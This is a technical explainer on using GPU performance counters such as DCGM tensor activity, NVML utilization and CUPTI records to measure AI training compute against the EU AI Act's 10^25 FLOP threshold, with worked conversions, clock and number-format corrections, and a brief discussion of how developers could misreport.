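# Accuracy and spoofability of GPU hardware performance counters as compute meters

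## What a compute meter must measure, and how a GPU counts its own work

A compute meter records how much arithmetic a computer has done, much as an electricity meter records kilowatt-hours. Developers train most large AI models on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which already contain registers that count some of their own activity. Chipmakers added these registers to help engineers find out why a program runs slowly. Some laws now attach duties to the amount of computation behind an AI model, so policy researchers have suggested using the registers to measure it. Ansari (2026) surveys twenty possible mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and describes adapting existing counters as the cheapest way to meter compute on the chip itself. Whether this would work depends on what the registers count.

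### FLOP, FLOP/s and the parts of a GPU

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that the chip stores in a binary version of scientific notation. FLOP also stands for a total of such operations, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second, just as speed is distance per unit of time. Writers often use "FLOPS" for both, but the distinction matters because laws have used both. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets a total of 10^25 FLOP over the training of a model. US Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and revoked in January 2025, also set a rate. As Ansari recounts, its reporting rules covered clusters with fast networking that were capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Because that threshold concerns capability, even an idle cluster can exceed it, while a much smaller cluster can reach the EU's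 total if it runs for long enough.

Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU, has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, one H100 would take about 320 years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand H100s running at half that rate would take a little over three weeks.

An H100 divides its work among 132 identical processing blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). A program launched on the GPU, called a kernel, consists of many threads, which the hardware runs in groups of 32 called warps. Each SM has two kinds of arithmetic unit that matter for metering. The ordinary units, which Nvidia calls CUDA cores, process one element per thread at a time and handle neural-network operations such as sums and activation functions. The tensor cores multiply small blocks of matrices. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study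 by Nvidia engineers, explains that a single instruction on the first generation of tensor cores multiplied two 16-by-16 blocks and added the result to a third, which took 8,192 FLOP. On the H100, the tensor cores of one SM deliver 4,096 16-bit FLOP per clock cycle, compared with 256 32-bit FLOP from its CUDA cores. Since training consists almost entirely of matrix multiplication, Pedersen and colleagues treat the CUDA cores' share as negligible.

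The peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second is 132 SMs times 4,096 FLOP per SM per cycle times a clock rate of roughly 1.83 billion cycles per second. The chip's power and temperature management changes the clock rate by hundreds of megahertz, several times a second, even under a steady load. A slower clock reduces the number of operations per second but not the number per cycle. So if a counter shows that the tensor cores were busy in half of all cycles, calculating total FLOP also requires the number of cycles that elapsed.

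### Performance counters and the tools that read them

A performance counter is a hardware register that advances whenever a chosen event occurs, such as an instruction executing or a cycle in which the tensor cores are active. Software reads the register at the start and end of an interval and takes the difference, or divides it by the number of cycles to get a fraction.

Nvidia provides several tools for reading this information. NVML, the Nvidia Management Library, reports device status, such as temperature, power draw and clock speed, and the GPU utilization percentage shown by the command-line tool nvidia-smi. DCGM, the Data Center GPU Manager, continuously monitors whole fleets of GPUs and reads their hardware counters with little overhead. CUPTI, the CUDA Profiling Tools Interface, is a library for building profilers. Nsight Compute profiles individual kernels and can count tensor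 operations separately for each number format, but it slows the program down.

DCGM is the natural candidate for a meter that must run all the time, but its readings are less direct than a count of FLOP. Nvidia's *Profiling* documentation defines SM activity as the fraction of time in which an SM had at least one warp active, averaged over all SMs. A warp waiting for data from memory counts as active. Tensor activity is the fraction of cycles in which the tensor-core pipeline was active. A tensor activity of 0.2 may come from a fifth of the SMs working at full capacity, from all of them working at a fifth of their capacity, or from all of them working at full capacity for a fifth of the interval. The difference matters to an engineer looking for a bottleneck, but not for metering compute, because the amount of tensor work is the same in each case.

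DCGM reports these values once a second by default and at most ten times a second. Each value is an average over an interval and does not show which kernel produced it. Reading the counters also requires administrator privileges on the host, so in an ordinary data center the person who collects the numbers works for the chips' owner or its tenant.

### Executed, required and declared operations

The compute behind a model can mean the operations the chips executed, the operations the model's formula requires, or the operations the developer declares.

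The number of required operations can be calculated without measuring the chip. Multiplying an M-by-K matrix by a K-by-N matrix takes 2MNK operations, since each of the MNK multiplications is paired with an addition. Training a dense large language model, which uses every parameter to process every token of text, takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each parameter and token, the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, takes two operations, and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes four.

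Executed operations usually exceed this figure. The software pads matrices to block sizes that suit the hardware and computes the padding in full. Developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputing them for the backward pass. A counter includes both the padding and the recomputation.

The declared figure is whatever the developer tells an authority, and it can differ from the other two through an honest mistake. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training job on 288 GPUs whose software reported a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 54.27%, which made it look like one of the best performers in the fleet. MFU is the FLOP/s that the model's formula calls for, divided by the chip's peak FLOP/s. The hardware counters put it at 25.58%. The model had a newer architecture that routes data through compressed internal representations, and nobody had noticed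 that the training software's formula did not fit it. A total declared from that formula would have been more than twice what the counters indicated. The counters exposed the mistake because they do not depend on anyone's description of the model. They also covered workloads that had no formula in place. Only about 20% of the fleet's workloads reported MFU at the time of the engineers' review.

### The EU threshold and its margin of error

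Regulators are interested in compute because it is the easiest ingredient of an AI model to monitor and control. Ansari names the properties that the policy literature relies on. Compute is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of machines and a great deal of power. It is excludable, because governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips. It is also quantifiable, and the amount used is a rough proxy for what a model can do, but this assumes that someone can measure that amount.

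Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Such a model counts as one "with systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, mitigate the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of reasonably foreseeing that it will, and must state its compute estimate and the method behind it. A counter records only work already done, so it cannot supply the estimate for a notification made in advance, though it can be used to check that estimate afterwards.

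The method is the subject of an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission (2025) lets providers work from the architecture, for which it gives the 6 × P × D approximation, or from the hardware. The hardware-based formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of GPUs, L the duration of use in seconds, H the peak performance of one GPU in FLOP/s, and U the average GPU utilization over that time. If the number of GPUs changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. If the GPUs are of different types, H becomes an average weighted by the number of each. Operations count equally whatever the precision of the numbers, so an 8-bit multiplication weighs as much as a 32-bit one.

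N and L come from inventories and job records, and H comes from a data sheet. Somebody has to measure or guess U, and the annex says little about it. For the formula to yield FLOP, U has to be the share of peak FLOP/s that the chips achieved, which is not what nvidia-smi displays as utilization. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. One concerns a language model trained for 370,000 hours on H100s, which at 989 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilization comes to about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the annex prints 6.5). But Pedersen and colleagues found an average MFU of about 20% in a two-week review of Nvidia's internal clusters, and a provider who assumed 50% for such a fleet would overstate its compute by a factor of 2.5.

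Providers may use any estimation method as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate "within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate", and they must document their assumptions and uncertainties. Because the margin is a percentage of the reported number, a provider that reports R is within it if the true value lies between 0.7R and 1.3R. The report may therefore be up to 23% below the true value or up to 43% above it. The margin covers the combined error from the chip count, the hours, the peak rate and U, so the error in a counter's measurement of U has to leave room for errors in the other three.

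The guidelines also do not require providers to count everything the chips executed. Providers need not count evaluations and safety tests, failed experiments that informed only the staff, the training of auxiliary models such as reward models, or the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory. They should count the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including data they later discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 go into the total. The legal quantity is therefore closer to required operations than to executed ones, with additions such as synthetic data generation. Even with a perfect count of executed operations, a provider would have to sort them by purpose before comparing the total with the 10^25 threshold, and the counters do not record purpose.

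Neither the threshold nor the margin seems to have changed in 2026, though the evidence on the guidelines is not quite complete. In November 2025, the industry association CCIA complained that the Commission's proposal to amend the Act missed the chance to raise an "outdated" threshold (Euronews, 2025). According to Ansari, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, had recommended a threshold of 10^26. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the provisions on general-purpose models are continuing as planned, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. An internal note cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. The Commission published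 the guidelines on 18 July 2025, and its page showed no newer version in May 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates them 18 July 2026, which is probably an error for 2025, though a reissue is possible.

A wrong figure can now lead to a fine. Since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, and the guidelines set the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. There is still no official standard for these models that might settle how to measure compute. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission had not yet requested any.

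### Accuracy and credibility

A counter that is to serve as a meter has to pass two tests, and success in one implies little about the other.

The accuracy test assumes that everyone cooperates, so the owner wants a true figure and configures the tools properly. It measures how far the reading differs from the operations executed, and how far those differ from the operations the law counts. Pedersen and colleagues worked under these conditions, because they were looking for waste in their own company's clusters, where nobody stood to gain from a false number. The allowable error is the 30% margin minus whatever the other terms of the formula have already used.

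The test of credibility assumes that the owner has a reason to misreport. Ansari finds that no current regime addresses this problem, since the EU, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary arrangement all rely on figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent technical check. A developer whose training run used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could declare 0.99 × 10^25 and stay within the permitted margin without altering a counter, although not in good faith, because the guidelines ask for its best judgement. To bring a run of 5 × 10^25 under the 10^25 threshold, the same developer would have to hide four fifths of the work. Precision of a few percent matters little for detecting an omission that large. An inspector would want to know who could alter the reading on its way out of the chip, and whether the alteration would leave a trace.

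Ansari considers existing counters the weakest of the proposed on-chip meters against an adversary, because they are accessible through firmware interfaces and were designed for debugging. An administrator needs no skill to blank the readings, since a single command pauses DCGM's collection of profiling data until someone resumes it. Honest engineers do this routinely when another profiler needs the same counters.

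## Choosing the reading: why GPU utilization percentages misstate the work done

The European Commission's hardware-based formula uses U, the share of peak FLOP/s that the chips achieved. The GPU utilization that nvidia-smi displays is the easiest percentage to get, but it measures something else and can overstate U by a factor of five or more. Nvidia's tools offer several finer readings, but only one tracks the chips' arithmetic closely enough to be useful.

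### GPU utilization

Nvidia's reference page for *nvmlUtilization_t*, the data behind the GPU utilization percentage, defines that percentage as the share of the most recent sampling interval in which the GPU was running at least one kernel. The interval lasts from a sixth of a second to one second, depending on the product. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how much of the chip the kernels occupied or what they computed.

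*Optimizing Facebook AI Workloads for NVIDIA GPUs* (Dankel and Wesolowski, 2019) describes the extreme case, in which a single-threaded kernel runs continuously on a GPU with 80 SMs and nvidia-smi shows 100% utilization. The paper compares this with SM efficiency, which measures the same thing as DCGM's SM activity and is about 1% here because the thread occupies only one SM. The gap is far wider in FLOP. An H100's tensor cores can deliver about 540,000 FLOP per clock cycle across its 132 SMs, while a single thread that completed one 32-bit multiplication and one addition every cycle would deliver two.

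Milder versions of this are common in practice. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, monitored 319 A100 GPUs at Princeton for ten days in the fall of 2024, covering 7,399 jobs. They ran an endless loop on a varying number of an A100's 108 SMs and found that DCGM's SM activity followed the number in use, while nvidia-smi could greatly overstate it. They found the same bias when they compared the two readings for each monitored job, and they say it can reach orders of magnitude. Half of the jobs averaged less than 5% SM activity. But most were single-GPU jobs, and only seven ran on more than one machine. They came from twelve university departments, with chemistry the largest user, so the figures are weak evidence of how busy the chips are in a large AI training run.

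A stalled training run at Samsung SDS, described by Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) in *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300*, shows the problem more directly. The team was training a 32-billion-parameter language model on 16 GPUs. After about five hours, one GPU ran out of data slightly before the others and moved on to the synchronization that precedes saving the model. The other fifteen were still waiting to combine their gradients, the adjustments computed in the backward pass. Each side waited for the other for three hours. Throughput was zero, but nvidia-smi showed 100% utilization on the fifteen GPUs because their communication kernels were still running. Power draw had fallen to about 190 watts per GPU, compared with 940 to 1,040 watts during real computation.

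If the company had used these percentages as U, the five hours of training would have entered the formula as 80 GPU-hours at peak speed, and the deadlock would have added another 45. The deadlock alone would have inflated the total by 56%, before any correction for the chips running below their peak during training.

This correction is usually the larger one. If a provider enters 100% for U, its estimate stays within the Commission's 30% margin only if its chips achieved at least 70% of their peak and the chip count, hours and peak rate are exact. The estimate would be about five times too high on the Nvidia clusters where Pedersen and colleagues found an average MFU of about 20%, so a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would appear to have reached the 10^25 threshold. The error would make the declared figure useless for comparing models, though it would not help a developer hide a large run.

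### The gap between NVML and kernel records

CUPTI can record when each kernel starts and ends, so its records should reproduce GPU utilization if that figure exactly matches its definition. A user on Nvidia's developer forum tried this in *Why the utilization from kernel activity records is not equal to GPU*, and the CUPTI figure was always lower than NVML's. With two processes training a small image classifier on the same GPU, two images at a time, CUPTI gave 50% and NVML gave 90%.

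The user suggested that NVML measures something closer to graphics engine activity, a DCGM reading of how long any part of the chip's graphics or compute engines was busy. When the user counted each kernel from when it entered the queue rather than when it began to execute, the CUPTI figure came close to NVML's per-process reading. This would fit the workload, since training on two images at a time launches many very short kernels with gaps between them. A reply in another thread, *GPU utilization*, also describes the nvidia-smi figure as a high-level version of engine activity. But nobody from Nvidia confirmed the explanation to the user, and the 90% and 50% come from one person's test. In a third thread, *Is there sample period change available for nvidia-smi?*, someone similarly complains that nvidia-smi reads higher than a recorded timeline of kernels, but the replies discuss only how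 often to sample.

The percentage is even less reliable when divided between programs that share a GPU. In *Questions on per-process GPU utilization*, a user ran two test programs that kept a GPU busy for 20% and 30% of the time when each ran alone. When they ran together, NVML attributed 50% to one and nothing to the other. A reply explained that the per-process figure does not support processes running at the same time. An auditor could not use this figure to separate a training run from other work on the same chip.

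### SM activity and occupancy

SM activity corrects the most obvious fault of GPU utilization because it averages over all the SMs. The single-thread kernel that shows 100% utilization in nvidia-smi shows about 1% SM activity. But SM activity still measures whether warps are present on an SM, not how much work they do, so a warp waiting for memory counts as active.

SM activity can stay at 100% while an SM does no arithmetic, because warps count as active even when they are waiting. Elvinger, Strati and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring GPU utilization one level deeper* that the hardware assigns threads to an SM in blocks, and a block's warps stay active on the SM until all its threads have finished. In each cycle, a scheduler picks a warp that is ready to issue an instruction and passes over those that are stalled, for example because their data has not arrived. Some waiting is normal,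 since the SM can work on one warp while another waits. The SM does no arithmetic only when all its warps are waiting.

SM activity also doesn't depend on the number of threads per block. A kernel that placed one thread on each of an H100's 132 SMs would do less than a thousandth of the arithmetic the chip can do, but it would show 100% SM activity, just as the single-thread kernel shows 100% GPU utilization. Nvidia therefore treats SM activity of 80% or more as necessary, but not sufficient, for effective use of the GPU.

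Occupancy seems like a natural refinement because it reflects how many warps an SM holds. DCGM defines it as resident warps divided by the maximum the SM supports, which is 64 on an H100. Dankel and Wesolowski used a version of it to find waste across Facebook's GPUs, where the workflow that consumed the most GPU time averaged eight active warps per SM.

Occupancy is a worse measure of arithmetic than SM activity, however, because a few warps can keep an arithmetic unit fully busy. Elvinger and colleagues ran four versions of a kernel that multiplies 64-bit numbers on an H100, allowing each thread to have from one to four independent multiplications under way at once. All four versions had an occupancy of 6.25%, or four warps per SM, but the 64-bit arithmetic units were 25% busy with one multiplication at a time per thread and 97% busy with four.

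Occupancy can also hide large differences in compute throughput when GPUs run language models. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) used Nsight Compute to profile four models on an H100. It measured the large matrix multiplications both while the models processed a new prompt and while they generated text one token at a time. Occupancy was about nine warps per SM in both phases, but average compute throughput was 92% of the chip's peak during prompt processing and 8% during generation, when the chip spent most of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory.

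### Tensor activity and memory activity

Tensor activity, the fraction of cycles in which the tensor-core pipeline was active, is the first of these readings that depends on the arithmetic itself. Kernels that only copy data or wait for other GPUs leave it at zero. It should therefore fall to zero in a deadlock like the one at Samsung, while SM activity would still include the SMs that the stalled communication kernels occupied.

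Different workloads can do the same amount of tensor work and all show a tensor activity of 20%, but SM activity helps to tell them apart. SM activity would be 100% for a kernel that ran on every SM but was limited by memory. It would be 20% for a small kernel that ran at full speed on a fifth of the SMs, and also for a training job that used the whole chip for a fifth of the interval and then waited for the network with its SMs empty. Only readings over shorter intervals could distinguish the small kernel from the training job.

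Tensor activity also includes work that contributes nothing to the result, which matters more for a compute meter. On an H100, the instruction that multiplies 16-bit matrices always processes 64 rows, and the software fills any missing rows with zeros. When a model generates text for a single user, one row is real and the other 63 are zeros. Siavashi and colleagues found that, for batches of one to eight requests, a throughput reading overstated the useful arithmetic by a factor of 8 to 64. Their reading comes from Nsight Compute rather than DCGM, but the tensor pipeline determines it in these kernels. They found no such waste in prompt processing, where the matrices have thousands of rows, and the same should hold for most training. The effect could matter for synthetic training data, because models produce it by generating text and the Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate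 it in some cases.

DCGM's memory activity is the fraction of cycles in which data moved to or from the GPU's main memory, and in practice it peaks at about 80%. An inspector can't infer FLOP from it alone, and it tends to be high when arithmetic is low. During text generation, Siavashi and colleagues measured memory throughput at 64% of its peak and compute throughput at 8%. An inspector can use memory activity to check the other readings, since a high value would explain why a chip with busy SMs had done little tensor work.

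### Stating the denominator

All these readings are fractions, and tools differ in what they divide by. In an example from Nvidia's documentation, a feature called Multi-Instance GPU splits an A100 into two partitions of 42 SMs each. With Nvidia's own load generator running on both, each partition shows an engine activity of about 98.6%, while the GPU as a whole shows 84.5%. Both figures are correct because the GPU has 98 SMs to allocate in this mode and the two partitions cover 84 of them, and 84/98 of 98.6% is 84.5%. Tensor activity differs in the same way, at 95% for each partition and 82% for the whole GPU.

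Even the figure for the whole device is too high for the Commission's formula, because the peak FLOP/s on the data sheet refers to all 108 SMs that the same documentation lists for an unpartitioned A100. Measured against 108 SMs, the two partitions together had a tensor activity of about 74%. A cloud customer whose partition had 42 of the 108 SMs would overstate its tensor work by a factor of about 2.6 if it reported the partition's 95% and multiplied it by the peak of a full GPU.

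The same problem occurs on an unpartitioned GPU. Elvinger and colleagues report that their Nsight Compute pipeline readings average only over SMs that executed at least one warp, so a kernel confined to a few SMs can still produce a high reading. For occupancy, Siavashi and colleagues found that the main kernel of a widely used attention program held 7.6 warps per SM. This is 12% of the 64 that the hardware allows, but 95% of the eight that fit in on-chip storage, given how much each of the kernel's warps needs.

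Studies use "SM utilization" for different quantities. Sheinberg and colleagues use it for DCGM's SM activity, Siavashi and colleagues for a throughput reading from Nsight Compute, and Elvinger and colleagues for the number of SMs that a kernel needs. An inspector who receives a percentage should ask which counter it came from, by exact name, and which SMs the tool averaged over.

Tensor activity is the only reading in the table that is a reasonable starting point for a FLOP estimate. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) estimates FLOP/s for jobs on a US supercomputer by multiplying pipeline activity by the chip's peak rate. Pedersen and colleagues also correct for the clock speed.

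| Reading | What it counts | What makes it too high or too low as a measure of arithmetic | Fitness for a FLOP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization (NVML, nvidia-smi) | Time in which at least one kernel was running | Too high when kernels use few SMs, wait for memory or wait for other GPUs; may also include gaps between short kernels | Unfit; shows only that the GPU was in use |
| Utilization rebuilt from CUPTI records | Time between the recorded start and end of kernels | Leaves out the gaps, but otherwise too high for the same reasons | Unfit |
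| SM activity | Time in which an SM held at least one warp, averaged over all SMs | Too high when warps wait or do work other than matrix multiplication | Poor; gives a rough ceiling on tensor activity |
| Occupancy | Resident warps as a share of the maximum | Too low when a few warps keep the arithmetic units busy; too high when many warps wait | Unfit |
| Tensor activity | Cycles in which the tensor-core pipeline was active | Too high when padding fills the matrices; too low when the CUDA cores do much of the arithmetic | Good, if combined with the clock speed and the chip's FLOP per cycle |
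| Memory activity | Cycles in which data moved to or from the GPU's main memory | Often high when arithmetic is low | Unfit alone; useful as a cross-check |

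## Converting tensor-core readings into operations

Tensor activity is a fraction of cycles, while the EU's threshold is a number of operations. An engineer can count the instructions that the tensor cores executed and multiply by the operations in each. Alternatively, the engineer can multiply tensor activity by the clock speed, the elapsed time and the number of operations that the chip can perform per cycle. The number of operations per instruction varies so much that the first method can easily be wrong by a factor of 16. Tensor activity avoids this problem and is available for a whole fleet. However, the operations per cycle depend on the number format, which tensor activity does not indicate.

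### Operations per instruction

Counting instructions is simple for the CUDA cores. In *Hierarchical Roofline Performance Analysis for Deep Learning Applications* (2020), Yang, Wang and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Nvidia counted FLOPs to compare programs with the limits of the V100, the first Nvidia GPU with tensor cores. They added up the additions, the multiplications and twice the number of fused multiply-adds, each of which does one multiplication and one addition. The counters leave out threads that the program has switched off.

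In one guide to measuring programs on the V100, tensor-core operations are calculated by multiplying the number of executed tensor-core instructions by 512. *Hierarchical Roofline Analysis* (2020), another guide for the V100, lists the same instruction counter. But Pedersen and colleagues give 8,192 FLOP per instruction for the same chip, 16 times as many.

Both figures are correct, but they refer to different levels of the software. Multiplying two 16-by-16 blocks takes 8,192 FLOP, and Nvidia's programming interface offers this multiplication as a single operation for a warp. Raihan, Goli and Aamodt (2018), in *Modeling Deep Learning Accelerator Enabled GPUs*, examined the compiled code for a GPU of the same generation, Volta, and found that the compiler turns this operation into 16 machine instructions. In each instruction, every group of four threads multiplies a 2-by-4 block by a 4-by-4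 block, which takes 32 multiply-adds. A warp has eight such groups, so one machine instruction does 256 multiply-adds, or 512 FLOP.

The right factor is 512 because the counter records machine instructions. Nvidia's *Profiling Guide* for Nsight Compute defines "instruction" in counter names as an assembly instruction, meaning one at the level of machine code. Multiplying the V100's counter by 8,192 would therefore overstate the work 16 times. Pedersen and colleagues avoid this mistake because their method does not use instruction counts. But they call the 16-by-16 operation an HMMA instruction, which is also the name of the machine instruction, so a reader could easily multiply this counter by their factor.

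On a Volta chip, the figure of 512 FLOP per instruction applies only when the tensor cores add up the products in 32-bit numbers. Raihan and colleagues found that with 16-bit addition, the compiler produces only eight machine instructions, so each one does 1,024 FLOP. Using 512 for such a program would miss half its work. The factor has also grown with later generations.

| Generation | Size of the matrix operation | Machine instructions per operation | FLOP per machine instruction |
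|---|---|---|---|
| Volta, sums in 32-bit numbers | 16 × 16 × 16 | 16 | 512 |
| Volta, sums in 16-bit numbers | 16 × 16 × 16 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Turing, 16-bit inputs | 16 × 16 × 16 | 4 | 2,048 |
| Ampere, 16-bit inputs | 16 × 8 × 16 | 1 | 4,096 |

No single conversion factor applies to Hopper, the H100's generation, or to its successor, Blackwell. A reply in the forum thread *What is the different between “SM: Pipe Tc Cycles Active”…* explains why. Each SM has four partitions with their own matrix units. Up to Ampere, one warp issues a matrix instruction in one partition. On Hopper, a group of warps can issue one instruction across all four partitions at once, and on Blackwell a single instruction can occupy either one SM or a pair of them. In another thread, *Number of floating point operations in one HMMA instruction*, a user asked for the factor and was told that there are too many variants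 and that the answer differs by variant and architecture. The reply recommended newer counters that report operations instead of instructions.

The matrix units remain inside the SM's partitions in all these designs, and the tensor-cycle counters record how long those units are busy, so an engineer who uses cycles doesn't need to know the shape of the instructions. The counter names can mislead on Blackwell, where Nsight Compute has one counter for the "tensor" pipeline and another for the "TC" unit that dispatches the instructions. The tensor counter is the right one to use, because the TC unit also does other work and its activity can exceed that of the matrix units.

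### MFU and OFU

The Commission's formula, C = N × L × H × U, multiplies GPUs, seconds, peak FLOP/s and utilization. If R is the number of operations that the model's formula requires, then

MFU = R / (N × L × H)

so MFU is the value of U that makes C equal to the required operations. Only someone who knows the model can calculate R.

Pedersen and colleagues derive a substitute for MFU from two DCGM readings. An active tensor pipeline performs roughly its peak number of operations per cycle, so tensor activity is approximately

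A ≈ actual FLOP per cycle / peak FLOP per cycle

The actual rate per second is the actual FLOP per cycle times the current clock speed, f. The peak rate is the peak FLOP per cycle times the maximum clock speed, f_max. Dividing one by the other gives

OFU = A × f / f_max ≈ actual FLOP/s / peak FLOP/s

The result is called overall FLOP utilization, or OFU, because it includes everything the tensor cores execute, whether or not the model's formula requires it. Replacing U with OFU makes C an estimate of executed operations. In tests on isolated matrix multiplications, OFU came within one to three percentage points of the true figure.

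The clock term can matter a lot. During a sustained multiplication of large matrices, an H100's clock averaged 1,352 MHz, which is 74% of the 1,830 MHz at which Nvidia rates its tensor cores. At that speed, 100% tensor activity would correspond to 74% of peak FLOP/s.

An example in Nvidia's DCGM documentation shows a similar gap. DCGM's load generator ran on an A100 at about 253 trillion FLOP/s while DCGM reported tensor activity of about 93%. The A100's data sheet gives a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, and 93% of that is 290 trillion, about 15% more than the chip delivered. A clock speed below the maximum would explain the difference, but the example does not include the clock speed.

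Each tensor-activity reading also has to be multiplied by the matching clock reading before averaging. Suppose a GPU spends half its time at 80% tensor activity and 1,400 MHz, because heavy work slows its clock, and the other half idle at 1,800 MHz. The average activity is 40% and the average clock is 1,600 MHz. Multiplying these averages overstates the work by 14%, because the average clock includes the faster idle period, when the GPU did no tensor work. Pedersen and colleagues multiply before averaging, although each clock reading is a momentary sample and therefore noisy.

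### The peak rate and its clock

The peak rate of a chip is

H = SMs × FLOP per cycle per SM × f_max

For 16-bit numbers on the H100, a maximum clock of 1,830 MHz gives the published 989 trillion FLOP/s.

By the same formula, instruction counts and tensor activity agree on the V100. According to Nvidia, a tensor activity of 100% is equivalent to issuing a tensor instruction every other cycle. If each of the four partitions in an SM issues a 512-FLOP instruction every other cycle, the SM performs 1,024 FLOP per cycle. With 80 SMs at 1,530 MHz, the chip reaches 125 trillion FLOP/s, the peak that Raihan and colleagues quote for a Volta GPU with 80 SMs. The rule of one instruction every other cycle does not seem to fit later chips, whose instructions each perform many more operations. Combining it with Ampere's 4,096 FLOP per instruction would give far too high a total.

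The choice of f_max changes the percentage even when the measurement stays the same. Yang and colleagues assumed a clock of 1,312 MHz for their V100, which gave a peak of 107 trillion FLOP/s. Their best matrix multiplication ran at 103.7 trillion, or 96.5% of that peak. The same result would be 83% of the 125 trillion peak.

On the H100 the problem is harder to notice, because the chip has two maximum clock speeds. Pedersen and colleagues explain that its SMs can run at up to 1,980 MHz, but tensor-core work in the formats common in AI training is limited to 1,830 MHz. An engineer who looks up the maximum SM clock will find the higher number. Using it in the peak formula gives 1,071 trillion FLOP/s, 8.2% above the published peak. Using it in the OFU formula gives an OFU 7.6% too low.

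These two errors cancel if the engineer makes both of them. The total number of operations is OFU times the peak rate times the elapsed time, and f_max appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. What remains, for each GPU, is

FLOP = A × f × SMs × FLOP per cycle per SM × seconds

The choice of maximum clock affects the total only when someone mixes the two values, for example by calculating OFU with 1,980 MHz and then multiplying by the published 989 trillion. An inspector who has the raw activity and clock readings can avoid this problem, but one who has only an OFU percentage needs to know which maximum clock the developer used.

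No public document gives a separate clock for the tensor cores in the GB200, a Blackwell product. Pedersen and colleagues use the SM clock of 2,062 MHz. At that clock, 148 SMs performing 8,192 FLOP per cycle each give the published peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s. This match is good evidence that 2,062 MHz is the right value for calculating the peak, but it is not a measurement of the clock.

### A day's work on 1,000 H100s

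Suppose 1,000 H100s run for 24 hours with an average tensor activity of 40% and a steady clock of 1,700 MHz. The OFU is 0.40 × 1,700 / 1,830, or 37.2%. If all the work uses BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, each GPU performs

0.40 × 1,700 million × 132 × 4,096 = 3.68 × 10^14 FLOP/s

Over one day (86,400 seconds), the 1,000 GPUs together perform 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. At this rate, the cluster would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 315 days.

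Without the clock correction, the total would be 7.6% too high. If the engineer divided by 1,980 MHz and multiplied by the published peak, the total would be 7.6% too low. Either error would use up a quarter of the Commission's 30% margin.

If the same cluster had used FP8, an 8-bit format, it would have performed 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP and reached the threshold in about 157 days, because tensor cores do twice as many FP8 operations per cycle as BF16 operations. In TF32, which runs at half the BF16 rate, the total would have been 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Tensor activity, clock and OFU are identical in all three cases, because a busy cycle counts the same in every format.

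### Number formats

OFU does not record the number format. This helps an engineer who wants to find waste, since a chip that is busy 40% of the time wastes the same share of its capacity in any format. But it is a problem for a regulator, because the Commission counts operations equally in every format, so the total depends on which format the chip used.

Pedersen and colleagues followed a training run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs for 711 hours. The run normally used a mixture of BF16, FP8 and a 4-bit format called NVFP4, but the team switched to BF16 alone several times for debugging. OFU rose during the BF16 periods even though the number of operations per second stayed roughly constant, because the same arithmetic takes up more of the chips' capacity in BF16. An inspector who watched only OFU would have wrongly concluded that the cluster was doing more operations per second.

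The conversion works reasonably well when the format is known. Pedersen and colleagues multiplied matrices on a GB200 in several formats and compared the speeds they calculated from OFU with the speeds they measured. For large matrices, the calculated speed relative to TF32 was 1.85 times for BF16 (1.78 measured), 3.51 times for FP8 (3.27 measured) and 6.75 times for NVFP4 (6.10 measured). The calculated ratios were therefore 4% too high for BF16 and 11% too high for NVFP4, which is small compared with the eightfold difference in peak rates between TF32 and NVFP4.

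Real training often mixes formats, so the conversion needs an average peak. If F_i is the number of operations executed in format i, and H_i the peak rate for that format, the effective peak is

H_eff = ΣF_i / Σ(F_i / H_i)

This is the harmonic mean of the peaks, weighted by operations. Each F_i / H_i is the time the chip would need for that part of the work at full speed, so the formula divides total operations by total time. If an H100 does 60% of its operations in FP8 and 40% in BF16, the effective peak is 1,413 trillion FLOP/s. An ordinary weighted average would give 1,583 trillion, which is 12% too high, because the slower BF16 operations take more than 40% of the time.

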